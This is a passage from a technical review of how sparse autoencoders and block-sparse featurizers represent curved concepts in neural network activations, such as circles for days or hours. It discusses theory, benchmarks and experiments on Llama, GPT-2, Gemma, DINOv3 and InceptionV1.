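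Strict capture is harder for an SAE because its coefficients are normally nonnegative, so two directions can reach only the part of the circle between them. Covering the whole circle takes at least three directions, and the active ones change from one part of the circle to another. A constant offset could keep two coefficients positive everywhere on the circle, but the offset would also be present when the input has nothing to do with the time of day.

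Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture occurs under ideal conditions. The dictionary must contain k directions that span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, its coherence must satisfy μ < 1/(2k − 1), and an ideal sparse decoder must choose the coefficients. The coherence bound is the classical one for signals made of k atoms. For a circle, k = 2, so μ must be below 1/3 and any two directions in the whole dictionary must be at least about 71 degrees apart, which rules out an SAE that tiles even one manifold finely.

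### Known shapes and a real network

To see when each regime occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six variants of each, scaled the resulting 48 manifolds to the same average size, and placed them at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of random points from four manifolds, with almost no noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 directions on two million of these sums. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest coefficients for each input, and k ranged from 3 to 25.

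For each manifold, the researchers picked the few directions that best explained its contribution, deleted all the other coefficients and measured how much of the contribution they could rebuild. The score peaked near k = 4. The SAE shared directions between unrelated manifolds when k was smaller and spread each manifold over redundant directions when k was larger.

The peak cannot mean complete capture, though, because four of these manifolds span about ten dimensions on average and would take about ten active directions to capture. Co-activation patterns separated the manifolds most cleanly for k between about 8 and 16, which fits this count better. The benchmark is also easier than a real network. Its 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available, so it doesn't meet the paper's definition of superposition, which requires more dimensions than the space has.

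The researchers then trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions. The designs were an SAE with an ℓ1 penalty; JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each direction; TopK; BatchTopK, which applies TopK's limit across a batch of inputs; and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. They repeated the test on the manifolds they had found for concepts such as colours, ages and years. Averaged over manifolds and designs, the explained variance kept rising as they allowed more directions, and levelled off only when the number of directions was well above the dimension of the manifold's subspace. Some excess is unavoidable when coefficients cannot be negative, but this only about doubles the number of directions needed, whereas Bhalla and colleagues say that dilution often involves ten times as many directions as dimensions.

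On the circle for the days of the week, different directions responded to different days. For calendar years, most SAEs had some directions that carried information about the decade and others that responded to years ending in a particular digit. The final-digit directions may have little to do with the curve, because Llama splits 1987 into two tokens, "198" and "7", and the researchers took activations from the last token.

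### Regrouping the pieces

If an SAE has spread a concept over many directions, one can try to find the group afterwards. Engels and colleagues did this by cosine similarity. But directions that span a subspace can be orthogonal to each other, and directions for distant parts of a curve need not be similar either. Bhalla and colleagues look instead at which directions are active together. For each input they record only whether direction i is active (s_i = 1) or not (s_i = −1), and they fit the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

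p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i), where the first sum runs over all pairs.

h_i accounts for how often direction i is active overall. The coupling J_ij is zero exactly when directions i and j are independent given all the others, so it leaves out links that arise only through a third direction. Captured manifolds give mostly positive couplings, because the whole group is active at once. Shattered manifolds give negative couplings, because one direction turns on as another turns off. Diluted manifolds give a mixture. A standard community-detection algorithm then groups directions with strong couplings of either sign.

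The researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine directions, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, how often one direction is active when another is, separated the three concepts best. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths failed to separate them. The test was small, and the researchers had used labelled data to choose the nine directions. Without labels, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias in one Llama SAE. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain the measurements in scientific text are.

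Bhalla and colleagues still call the method unreliable and a workaround, because directions that respond to several concepts blur the pattern. In the SAE they used, about 64 of 32,768 directions are active at a time, so an average direction is active once in 512 tokens, and two unrelated ones coincide about once in 262,000. Distinguishing mutually exclusive directions from unrelated ones therefore takes millions of tokens. Co-activation can also link separate concepts that occur in the same texts. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups SAE features by the mutual information between their on-off patterns and keeps 814 groups of at least four features. Such a group could be the pieces of one curve or several concepts from one topic.

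### The cost of covering

How many directions does tiling take? Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a concept whose points fill a sphere of radius t, or at least a patch of one, in a d-dimensional subspace. For each point, the SAE may combine at most k directions, with any coefficients, and must come within a distance ε of the point. If k is less than d, the number N of directions in the dictionary must satisfy

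N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((d−k)/k),

where the constant C depends on d, k and the size of the patch. If k is at least d, then d directions are enough and the error is zero.

The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a flat subspace, and the points on the sphere within ε of that subspace form a thin band whose area is at most a constant times (ε/t)^(d−k). N directions form at most kN^k groups of k or fewer. The bands of these groups must cover the patch, so N^k must be at least a constant times (t/ε)^(d−k), and taking the kth root gives the bound.

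For an error of a tenth of the radius and d = 3, the factor (t/ε)^((d−k)/k) is 100 with one active direction and about 3 with two. At the same error, a circle with one active direction at a time needs exactly 16 directions, or 32 if coefficients cannot be negative. Geometry alone doesn't force an SAE to use this many, because many SAEs have 64 or more active directions per token and could easily use two or three of them on a circle.

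The assumption that the concept fills a patch of the sphere excludes thin curves, which need far fewer directions. With one active direction per point, a curve of length L at a constant distance from the origin needs only about L/(2ε) directions, however many dimensions it bends through. In a six-dimensional subspace with an error of ε = t/10, the factor in the bound is 100,000, but about 50 directions are enough for a curve of length 10t. For a feature like Claude's character count, a bound based on the subspace's dimension therefore greatly overstates the number of directions needed.

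### Why an ℓ1 penalty favours covering

Dalili and Mahdavi's second result concerns what the training objective rewards. Suppose the dictionary contains an orthonormal basis v₁, …, v_d of the concept's subspace, which is the ideal case of capture. For an activation h, an SAE with an ℓ1 penalty tries to make

½‖h − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

small, where the columns of D are the directions and a holds the coefficients. Because the basis is orthonormal, the best coefficients are the coordinates of h with their magnitudes shrunk by λ, as in the lasso. If every coordinate is larger than λ, each one leaves an error of exactly λ, and the residual is

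r = λ(±v₁ ± v₂ ± … ± v_d),

with the signs of the coordinates. Its length is λ√d.

The basis can be checked with the same certificate test as in gridless recovery, which it fails if any candidate atom has a correlation above λ with the residual r. Here the candidates are all the unit vectors in the subspace, and the one that points along r has a correlation of λ√d, so the basis fails whenever d is at least 2. Adding that vector to the dictionary lowers the objective at h by at least ½λ²(√d − 1)². The objective falls by at least as much at every other point whose coordinates have the same signs as those of h and exceed λ in absolute value, and it doesn't increase at any point.

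On a circle of radius 1 with λ = 0.1, the objective for a point midway between the two basis directions is 0.131 with the basis and 0.095 with a single direction aligned with the point. Most of the difference comes from the penalty, since two coefficients of 0.61 have a larger sum than one of 0.9. The atomic norm of the polygon was largest midway between two atoms for the same reason.

To apply this to training, Dalili and Mahdavi take a spare direction that is inactive for these points and rotate it towards r. The average objective stays constant until the correlation passes λ, then falls, so the true basis does not minimize the objective if the dictionary has a spare direction. This doesn't prove that training would leave the true basis, because gradient descent has no slope to follow where the objective is constant. The guaranteed reduction also halves with each extra dimension, since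 the new direction lowers the objective only for points with one pattern of signs.

They also argue, informally, that the process repeats until every point of the sphere is within an angle of order λ/t of some direction, which takes about (t/λ)^(d−1) directions. The test itself doesn't imply this stopping point. With any finite dictionary, the residual is longer than λ at every point that no direction hits exactly, so adding a direction always helps a little. The limit on tiling must come from the shrinking savings and from directions being more useful elsewhere in the SAE.

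Dalili and Mahdavi say their theorem explains why Bhalla and colleagues found dilution, but I think it explains at most part of it. The ideal solution under their objective has one active direction per point, which is shattering, not dilution, and only one of the five designs in the Llama experiment has an ℓ1 penalty. In their own simulations of a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs also spread each shape over tens to hundreds of similar directions, which suggests a broader cause. A limit on the number of active directions creates a similar incentive, because a direction saved on one concept can be used for another.

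### Does tiling crowd out rarer concepts?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat an SAE's directions as a budget. They rank the concepts by frequency and assume that the ith one occurs with probability p_i proportional to i^−(1+α). If the SAE spends n_i directions on it, the loss on that concept is L(n_i), which they take to fall like n_i^−β. The SAE then divides its N directions so as to minimize

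Σ p_i L(n_i).

This form of the loss assumes that each direction represents one concept and that different concepts lie in orthogonal subspaces. Real features violate these assumptions to some extent.

The best division makes n_i proportional to p_i^(1/(1+β)). If β is larger than α, the gains from tiling shrink fast enough that the number of concepts with at least one direction grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, that number grows only like N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and nearly all new directions go to concepts the SAE already represents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for instance, an SAE ten times larger represents only about five times as many concepts. A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where the most common concept was a manifold with a small β and all the others were discrete, an SAE with 100 million directions represented only 3 million concepts.

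The value of β depends on the shape. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 directions on a circle and found that tiling reduces the loss slightly. The gains are small because a few evenly spaced directions already bring the sum of the coefficients close to its minimum. For an average point, the sum exceeds the minimum by 27% with 4 directions, 5.5% with 8 and 0.6% with 24. Spheres in six to eight dimensions have room for many more directions. On these spheres, the researchers measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 directions.

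When the points also varied in length, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about 2d directions, enough for one positive and one negative direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues think this case is more realistic because features in real networks vary in strength, and they call it probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause bad scaling.

This seems to contradict Dalili and Mahdavi, whose test rejects the basis at any length well above λ. The encoder probably explains the discrepancy, because their theorem assumes the best possible coefficients for every point, whereas a standard SAE activates a direction when a linear reading passes a fixed threshold. A threshold that picks out a narrow arc at length 1 picks out about a third of the circle at length 2 and nothing at length 0.5. TopK SAEs compare the readings with each other, so variation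 in length doesn't necessarily stop them from tiling, but Michaud and colleagues tried only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on these shapes.

The paper leaves the question open for real SAEs. In two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, feature frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. From this, the paper puts α at about 0.5 to 0.7. But in its own model the exponent is −(1 + α), which would make α negative and the scaling harmless for any β. Neither estimate of α is reliable, because tiling would itself change how often each direction is active.

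Michaud and colleagues also looked for nearly duplicate directions, which dense tiling would produce. They found few in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, where some SAEs had 10 to 100 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the SAE they examined, none of those neighbours was active on any of the more than 250 million tokens tested. An SAE for the image network Inception-v1 had a larger share of very similar pairs, though these may just be duplicates. This check can only detect very fine tiling. Neighbouring directions have a similarity of only 0.966 when 24 of them are spaced evenly around a circle, so the Gemma result is compatible with a lot of coarser tiling.

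*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of two models and found that estimates of a layer's dimension and curvature helped predict how quickly reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows. In a separate experiment with 150 synthetic manifolds, dimension governed how quickly the error fell, and curvature governed the error that remained at the largest dictionary size. This supports the idea that β depends on shape. But most layers had SAEs of only two sizes. The measurements also describe a layer's activations as a whole, so they do not show whether common curved features take up directions that could have represented rare concepts.

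### How far the comparison with a grid goes

A manifold tiled by a fixed list of directions is much like a signal-processing grid. A value between two listed directions activates both, and a finer list makes neighbouring directions more alike. Someone has to merge the pieces afterwards, as they would merge duplicated neighbours on a fine grid.

Merging is much easier on a grid, though, because every grid point has a known θ. An SAE's directions have no particular order and no θ values attached, so researchers first have to work out which ones belong together and then use inputs with known values to find out which values each one covers.

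An SAE learns where to place its directions, whereas an engineer chooses the spacing of a grid and needs only more computation to refine it. Each direction an SAE adds to one curve leaves one fewer for other concepts. The directions it learns can also change from one training run to the next. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different random starting points. On average, a direction had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other runs. Most directions reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group almost never did. Together, the unstable directions still spanned similar subspaces in every run.

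We would expect this if each run tiled the same shapes differently, but it is weak evidence for curves. Many of the unstable directions respond to punctuation or fragments of words, and their subspaces have an effective dimension of about 60% of GPT-2's 768, far more than a few curves would fill. Bhalla and colleagues made a more direct comparison across their SAE designs. The individual directions agreed only weakly, while the patterns of activity on the points of a known manifold agreed strongly.

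An SAE's objective can also be changed to count a whole group of directions as one unit, so that spanning a subspace is penalized no more than pointing at a single value. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that this kind of block sparsity is the right assumption when activations are sparse sums of manifolds, and Dalili and Mahdavi build their own SAE on it. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) cautions that training may not gather a concept in a group, even if the group has enough room for it.

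## What has been built that treats a curved feature as one unit?

The simplest change to an SAE is to give each feature a small block of directions instead of one. The feature can then contribute any vector in the subspace that its block spans, so two directions are enough for a circle that represents the hour of the day. Other methods follow a curve more closely by using flat patches that need not pass through the origin, using quadratic surfaces, or learning the curve itself.

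### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues develop the block approach in *Structuring Sparsity*. A featurizer is any method that breaks activations into features, and theirs are block-sparse. They start from the additive mixture of manifolds and assume that each manifold lies in a subspace of b dimensions. An activation then has the form

x = Σ D_g z_g, with the sum running over the active blocks.

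The columns of D_g are the directions in block g, and the b numbers in z_g give a position in the block.

Suppose that each block is usually inactive, that an active one takes any position in a ball with equal probability, and that the noise is Gaussian. Fel and colleagues show that the most probable code minimizes

½‖x − Σ D_g z_g‖² + λ · (number of active blocks).

The penalty for an active block is the same at every position, so using all b coordinates adds no more penalty than using one. The formula for λ compares a probability with a probability density, so it depends on the units of z_g. The argument therefore supports the form of the penalty better than any particular value of λ.

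Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general. The three featurizers approximate it with a single linear encoding step, followed by a rule that selects blocks:

- The Vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the k blocks with the largest ‖z_g‖.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps k blocks, but its directions are orthonormal within each block, and its encoder is the transpose of the decoder times one learned number.
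- The Group Lasso version adds the penalty λΣ‖z_g‖ and shrinks each block towards zero.

The shrinkage rule of the Group Lasso version replaces z_g with

max(1 − τ/‖z_g‖, 0) · z_g,

where τ is a learned threshold. With τ = 1, the code (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2), which points in the same direction. The ordinary lasso rule would shrink each coordinate separately to (2, 3) and turn the vector by about three degrees. On a 24-hour circle, that would move the time by 13 minutes.

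All three versions allow negative coefficients, so unlike an ordinary SAE, they can cover a whole circle with two directions.

When the directions within each block are orthonormal, Σ‖z_g‖ is the group-lasso norm, whose atoms are all the unit vectors in each block's subspace. A block-sparse featurizer therefore already has a continuous dictionary, although each block's atoms span a flat subspace.

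This penalty also removes the instability that Dalili and Mahdavi found under the ℓ1 penalty. For an activation that lies in one block, the best code shortens it by λ, so the residual has length λ. No unit vector can have a correlation above λ with this residual, so the block passes the certificate test that the orthonormal basis failed. Adding a direction inside the block therefore brings no gain.

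For a circle around the origin, the block contains no unnecessary atoms, because every direction in the plane corresponds to some hour. A curve such as Claude's character count occupies only a small part of its six-dimensional subspace, so a block for it would fit vectors far from the curve as easily as vectors on it. A block also cannot separate two values of the same concept, because their sum is another vector in the block.

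### A test with known shapes

Fel and colleagues first used artificial activations, built from 128 shapes placed at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Half were line segments, and the rest were circles, spheres, helices and other curved shapes. Each activation was the sum of points from four shapes, without noise. The shapes' subspaces have nearly 240 dimensions in total, so this benchmark involves superposition, unlike the earlier one by Bhalla and colleagues.

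For each shape, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicted when the shape was present. They then measured how much of the shape's contribution this block alone could reconstruct. The average R², the fraction of variance explained, was between 0.93 and 0.97 for the three block-sparse featurizers, compared with 0.99 for an oracle that knew the active subspaces.

A TopK SAE scored only 0.53, although it could use as many directions for each shape as the shape's subspace has dimensions. Its coefficients could be negative, so two well-placed directions would have been enough for a circle. The low score therefore comes from the directions it learned.

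These data fit the block model exactly, and the scores are from each method's best settings. Scores will probably be lower on activations that fit the model less well.

SMixAE, which Francel designed for language models, also gives each feature several coordinates. It passes a linear projection of the activation through a leaky rectifier, which shrinks negative values, and then compresses each group of outputs to a few coordinates. It selects the strongest groups across a batch of inputs.

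On the artificial data, SMixAE scored 0.71. When Fel and colleagues removed the rectifier and selected groups separately for each input, the score rose to 0.85. They report only the combined effect, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing the rectifier.

### What blocks find in vision networks

In a real network, nobody knows the true parts, and larger blocks always reconstruct activations better. Fel and colleagues therefore compared description lengths, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. The total includes the list of active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

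Blocks make the list of active directions much shorter. Naming 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions, naming the same 24 directions individually, out of 12,288, takes about 247 bits.

They applied this test to DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. They required the code to explain 80% of the variance, a level at which DINOv3's classification and segmentation are barely worse. At every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, the Grassmannian featurizer needed fewer bits with blocks than with single directions. It needed the fewest with two to four directions per block. For the Vanilla version, the best block size ranged from one to three, so single directions were sometimes best.

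These comparisons hold the number of blocks fixed, so a featurizer with three directions per block has three times as many directions as the SAE it is compared with. The description length accounts for the extra numbers, but a comparison with equal numbers of directions would show more clearly what grouping contributes.

Fel and colleagues conclude that the average concept in DINOv3 has two to four dimensions. Even when a block had 16 directions, the stable rank of its coordinates levelled off near three on average. But the stable rank mostly reflects the strongest directions. The effective rank, which gives weaker directions more weight, was about ten for the Vanilla and Grassmannian versions at this block size and about three for Group Lasso. The figure of two to four therefore describes the dominant variation within a concept, and some blocks also vary weakly along many more dimensions.

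One DINOv3 block tracks how much sunlight reaches an object, and another tracks cast shadows. In renders of twelve 3D models under a moving sun, both blocks responded to the lighting on every model. The length of the sunlight block's code followed the true brightness. An SAE coefficient can also vary in strength, so tracking brightness this way does not require a block.

The block's role is clearer in the example from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Researchers had previously found neurons that each detect curved lines within a narrow range of orientations, and SAE features that fill most of the gaps between them. A single Grassmannian block with 16 directions was active at every orientation.

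To see how the block represents orientation, Fel and colleagues drew curved lines at many angles θ and split the block's contribution into Fourier harmonics:

m(θ) = Σ (u_ω cos ωθ + v_ω sin ωθ), with ω = 1, 2, 3, …

The first three harmonics account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second harmonic repeats every 180 degrees, which may explain why some curve-detecting neurons respond equally to a curve and its reverse.

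Any response can be written as a sum of harmonics, so the researchers also checked whether noise could produce the higher ones. They gave the block an input that kept only the first harmonic and replaced everything else with equally strong random noise. Each higher harmonic then held about 0.04% of the variance. This is strong evidence that the loop bends through more than two dimensions.

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would suit language poorly if applied directly, so their results don't settle how well blocks work in language models.

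### Subspace-aware SAEs

Dalili and Mahdavi tried a similar design, the subspace-aware SAE (SASA), on language models. It also keeps the few groups with the largest norms and allows negative coefficients. Group k, with encoder E_k and decoder D_k, contributes D_kE_k times the activation. SASA penalizes the nuclear norm of each D_kE_k, which pushes a group with eight directions toward using only as many dimensions as its feature needs.

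Their recovery theorem assumes that the activations are spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace and that only one group can be active at a time. If each group has at least d directions and the penalty weight λ is positive and below t²/d, then every minimizer of the objective assigns the whole sphere to one group, and that group's decoder spans exactly the d-dimensional subspace containing the sphere.

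The proof looks at the cost of using a group. Let m be the mean square, along one direction, of the points that the group handles, averaged over all activations. Balancing the error against the penalty gives a cost for this direction of

λ − λ²/(4m), provided that m is above λ/2.

This is close to λ whether the group handles many points or few, so dividing the points between two groups nearly doubles the total. For a circle of radius 1 with λ = 0.1, the total is 0.19 with one group and 0.33 with two, if one group handles the points nearer the horizontal axis and the other handles those nearer the vertical axis.

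By the same calculation, it is best to ignore a direction when m is below λ/2, which is a problem for rare features. A circle of radius 1 that appears in a fraction p of the activations has m = p/2, so λ = 0.1 would eliminate every such circle that appears in fewer than 10% of them. Keeping rare features requires a much smaller λ, which also weakens the pressure to keep common ones in a single group.

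Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that SASA should need less training data. They prove that a number of samples proportional to d²(t/ε)² times a logarithmic factor is enough to find the subspace to within error ε. An SAE that tiles the sphere with N directions needs about N ln N samples just to use each direction once, and N grows exponentially with d.

These bounds do not show an advantage in data efficiency for low-dimensional features. For a circle in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations, with an error of a tenth of the radius and 95% confidence, about 530,000 samples are enough for SASA, though it may need far fewer. Using each of 16 tiling directions once takes about 90 samples, but this is only a minimum, and tiling may need far more. Evidence of data efficiency therefore has to come from experiments.

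Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on one layer each of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and compared it with SAEs that other researchers had released:

| | GPT-2, SAE | GPT-2, SASA | Mistral 7B, SAE | Mistral 7B, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 million | 150 million | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Active coefficients | 60 | 60 | 285 | 80 |
| Variance explained | 99.1% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
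| Mean absorption | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.0% | 18.3% |

Absorption is a failure in which a general feature does not activate because a more specific one has taken its place. For example, a feature for words that start with S might not activate on one of those words if that word has its own feature. The benchmark measures absorption for the first letters of words.

SASA matched the released SAE on GPT-2 with half as many training tokens and did better on Mistral, where it also used far fewer coefficients. But the released SAEs differ from SASA in more than grouping. The comparison also doesn't show that the SAEs needed the extra data, because it includes no SAE trained on the smaller number of tokens.

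A second experiment on GPT-2 used the same data, token budget and training schedule for all the designs. SASA's mean absorption was 4.6%, compared with 11.4% for a TopK SAE and 26.7% for a ReLU SAE. SASA and the TopK SAE had almost the same automated interpretability score (0.833 and 0.831), but SASA explained slightly less of the variance (98.9%, compared with 99.3%).

Grouping appears to reduce absorption, but selecting the largest coefficients may account for much of the gap in the table. The benchmark also tests first letters, which are 26 separate categories, so it provides little evidence about curves.

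The most relevant example is a SASA group in GPT-2 that has six directions and responds to days, months, years and seasons. The SAE used by Engels and colleagues spread days, months and years over 35 directions. SASA has combined what that SAE split up, but it has also put several concepts into one unit. Capturing 90% of the variance across such time words in GPT-2's raw activations takes 14 dimensions, so six directions cannot capture that much.

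Dalili and Mahdavi also plot the months in a circle within this group. They made the plot by fitting a linear map from the six coordinates to twelve evenly spaced points in calendar order. Such a map would match about half the variance of the target points even if the coordinates were random, so the plot is weak evidence of a circle. They acknowledge that finding a subspace does not give an interpretable coordinate system inside it.

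### Patches and quadratic surfaces

A block's subspace always passes through the origin, but a short piece of a curve usually lies near a line or plane that does not. A mixture of factor analyzers can represent such pieces. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, apply this older statistical model to language models. It assumes that each activation comes from one of many regions:

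x = μ_c + W_c z + noise.

Here μ_c is the centre of region c, the columns of W_c are the few directions in which the region extends, and z gives the position within it.

A region can follow part of a curve more closely than a subspace can, but covering the whole curve may take several regions, which is a problem when someone wants one unit per concept. *MAxBench* trained a mixture with 9,000 regions and represented each concept by the single region that best distinguished it from other text. If a concept extends along a curve, that region could cover only part of it.

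A more serious limitation is that each activation in a mixture belongs to exactly one region. The artificial data has 128 shapes, four of them active, so a mixture would need a separate region for each of more than ten million combinations. It can give an activation weights in several regions, but these weights add up to one and express uncertainty about which region is correct.

The mixture scored an R² of only 0.38 on those data. Fel and colleagues then kept its learned directions but fitted each activation as a sum of contributions from several regions, which raised R² to 0.88. The mixture had therefore found useful subspaces. However, the fix abandons the model's assumption that each activation comes from a single region, and they describe it as a heuristic.

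*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) combines an SAE with a variational autoencoder, whose encoder includes randomness. The hybrid did better than SAEs of equal capacity in most tests, which included language-model activations. The paper's recovery theorem assumes that each data point lies on one of several manifolds, so it does not cover sums of several active concepts.

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use quadratic functions. Each feature multiplies two linear readings of the activation:

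f_j(x) = (l_j · x)(r_j · x).

Adding such features gives other quadratic functions, which can pick out curved regions. For example, x₁² + x₂² has the same value everywhere on a circle around the origin, so a combination of two features can respond to the whole circle, but it does not indicate where on the circle the activation lies. Each f_j also has the same value at x and −x, so if nothing else is active, the features cannot distinguish opposite points.

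The autoencoder reconstructs the product of every pair of entries of x instead of x itself. For Qwen3-0.6B, whose activations have 1,024 entries, there are about a million products. Dooms and Gauderis avoid computing them individually by rewriting the squared error in terms of inner products between features.

To find groups of features that belong together, the method compresses 16,384 features into 2,048 mixtures. The compression weights show which features interact. For each candidate group, the method combines the ten strongest members into one quadratic function and takes the three input directions that affect it most.

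The procedure therefore chooses the subspace from the weights alone, although real activations are still plotted to see the shape. One plot shows an off-centre circle for the first digits of years, and another shows a triangle for different senses of "new".

Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates and published the most interesting ones. They report that most concepts looked linear, although roughly half the plots also showed some nonlinear structure. They did not test whether changing an activation along these shapes changes the model's output.

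Their autoencoders' overall reconstructions were more than 99% similar across random starting points. This figure doesn't measure whether the individual features were more stable than SAE directions, since two SAEs can also reconstruct activations almost identically with different directions.

### Learning the curve itself

None of the featurizers above includes an explicit curve a(θ) or estimates θ. Researchers can add a curve afterwards by studying one block at a time. Fel and colleagues explain that they need to separate the concepts first because standard manifold-learning methods expect a single manifold. When several concepts are active, these methods recover the joint shape that the sum traces out.

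The researchers fitted a Kohonen map to the contributions of a block in SDXL, an image generator. The map is a grid of points that bends to follow the data, so each grid position corresponds to a vector on a curved surface. Setting the block to successive grid points changed the generated images gradually, for example from one kind of hat to another. The grid coordinates play the role of θ, but the researchers could not interpret the axes. They gave example images as evidence and did not measure how often such steering works.

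A researcher who already has labelled values of θ can test hypotheses about the feature's shape. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* compares candidate shapes for a feature and finds circles, lines and clusters in a study of temporal reasoning. This method needs a known concept with known values, so it cannot replace a featurizer that searches for unknown concepts.

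The curve block in InceptionV1 is closer to the dictionaries of signal processing. If we know the vectors u_ω and v_ω and leave out the small higher harmonics, we can write its curve explicitly as a linear map applied to equally spaced sinusoids. The exact semidefinite program from signal processing therefore applies to it. The researchers could measure these vectors because they had drawn the images and knew every θ.

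Work on natural images went further in learning continuous dictionaries, long before SAEs became popular for language models. In 2000, Hyvärinen and Hoyer learned small subspaces from image patches, choosing the number of dimensions by hand. These subspaces are an early form of the blocks above.

The sparse manifold transform, which Chen, Paiton and Olshausen introduced in 2018, keeps a finite dictionary but gives its entries coordinates. It first computes an ordinary sparse code α_t for each frame t of a video. It then learns a matrix P that makes the codes of successive frames move along nearly straight lines, by minimizing the average of

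‖P(α_t − ½α_{t−1} − ½α_{t+1})‖²

under a constraint that prevents P from shrinking to zero. Each column of P is the position of one dictionary entry in a new space, where entries that represent neighbouring positions of a moving edge end up close together.

This supplies an order, which an SAE's tiled directions lack. But the order comes from time, because objects in a video move gradually. In text, any other word may follow "Monday", so a language model would need another source of information about which values are neighbours.

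Olshausen and others also studied models that learn transformations together with the dictionary. An ordinary dictionary entry d then becomes a curve,

a(s) = e^{sA}d,

where A is a learned matrix and s says how far to shift or rotate the pattern. If A generates rotations at whole-number frequencies, a(s) is a finite Fourier series, like the orientation curve in InceptionV1. The semidefinite program would again apply once A and d are known, but learning them is not a convex problem.

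These models describe images compactly because one A can apply to many dictionary entries. For example, a shift moves every edge in the same way. Days, colours and character counts have no obvious transformation in common, so a featurizer for language might have to learn a separate curve for each concept.

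## Do the guarantees carry over to activation space?

The guarantees of gridless recovery assume that the user knows the formula for a(θ), that the atoms in the signal are far enough apart or have positive weights, and that a solver finds the exact minimum. A radar engineer can work out a(θ) from the wavelength and the antenna positions before seeing any data, but someone studying a network has to estimate it from the same kind of activations they want to explain.

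### The curve is an estimate

A dual certificate proves that a decomposition has the smallest total weight for a given dictionary, but not that the dictionary is right. If the estimated curve is slightly wrong, the solver fits the wrong atoms, much as a grid-based solver does when a tone falls between grid points.

Gurnee and colleagues could average the activations at each of 150 known character counts. Without such labels, even θ is ambiguous. In the additive mixture of manifolds, a concept is a set of points, and any smooth one-to-one relabelling of the points leaves the set unchanged. A method might learn a circle for the hours on which θ starts at five o'clock, runs backwards and moves faster in the morning than at night, and its reconstructions would be just as good as with the usual clock.

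This matters less for the separation conditions than one might expect, because the Fisher distance between two atoms doesn't depend on the labelling. Using distance along the curve as θ also leaves only the starting point and direction to choose. But equal distances along the curve may not correspond to equal changes in the concept. Claude's character-count features cover wider ranges as the count grows, so ten characters probably take up less of the curve late in a long line than early on. Converting θ into characters still requires labelled examples. Surfaces are harder. A bowl like the one for colours can't be flattened without distorting distances, so it has no equally natural pair of coordinates.

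### Overlap between concepts replaces separation

Two radar targets at nearly the same angle are hard to tell apart. In the model that Bhalla and colleagues use, two atoms from the same curve never occur together, because each active concept contributes exactly one point. For example, a line of text has one character count at any given token. However, the subspaces of different concepts can overlap, so that a reading of one concept picks up the others.

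Suppose 64 concepts are active in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, and each adds a unit vector in a random direction. Along any single direction, the other 63 contribute interference of about √(63/4096), or 0.12. For a concept on a flat circle of radius one, this moves the estimated angle by about 7 degrees, or half an hour on a 24-hour clock. If the 64 subspaces are known and linearly independent, fitting them jointly removes the interference.

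Identifying the active subspaces is harder. The classical coherence inequality K < ½(1 + 1/μ) also holds for groups with orthonormal directions, if μ is the largest inner product between unit vectors from two different subspaces. For two random six-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, that inner product is typically a little under 0.08. If μ = 0.08 for the whole dictionary, the guarantee covers six active concepts, far fewer than the 64 or more directions that many SAEs use per token. The inequality is pessimistic here too, so recovery may still succeed with more than six.

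Related concepts probably overlap more than random ones. Dalili and Mahdavi's featurizer put days, months, years and seasons into one group of six directions. Gurnee and colleagues warn that many other features may share a subspace found with PCA. They consider their ablation safer because the character count is active almost all the time, which leaves less room for other features in its subspace.

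### How many values fit on one curve?

A network might still represent two values of one concept at once, for example when a sentence compares two dates or when two days are both still possible answers. The following two examples are this reference's own calculations.

The first is the circle in a plane, where the sum of two weighted points can equal a single weighted point. On a 24-hour circle, 6:00 and 12:00 with equal weights give the same vector as 9:00 with a larger weight, and two opposite hours with equal weights cancel.

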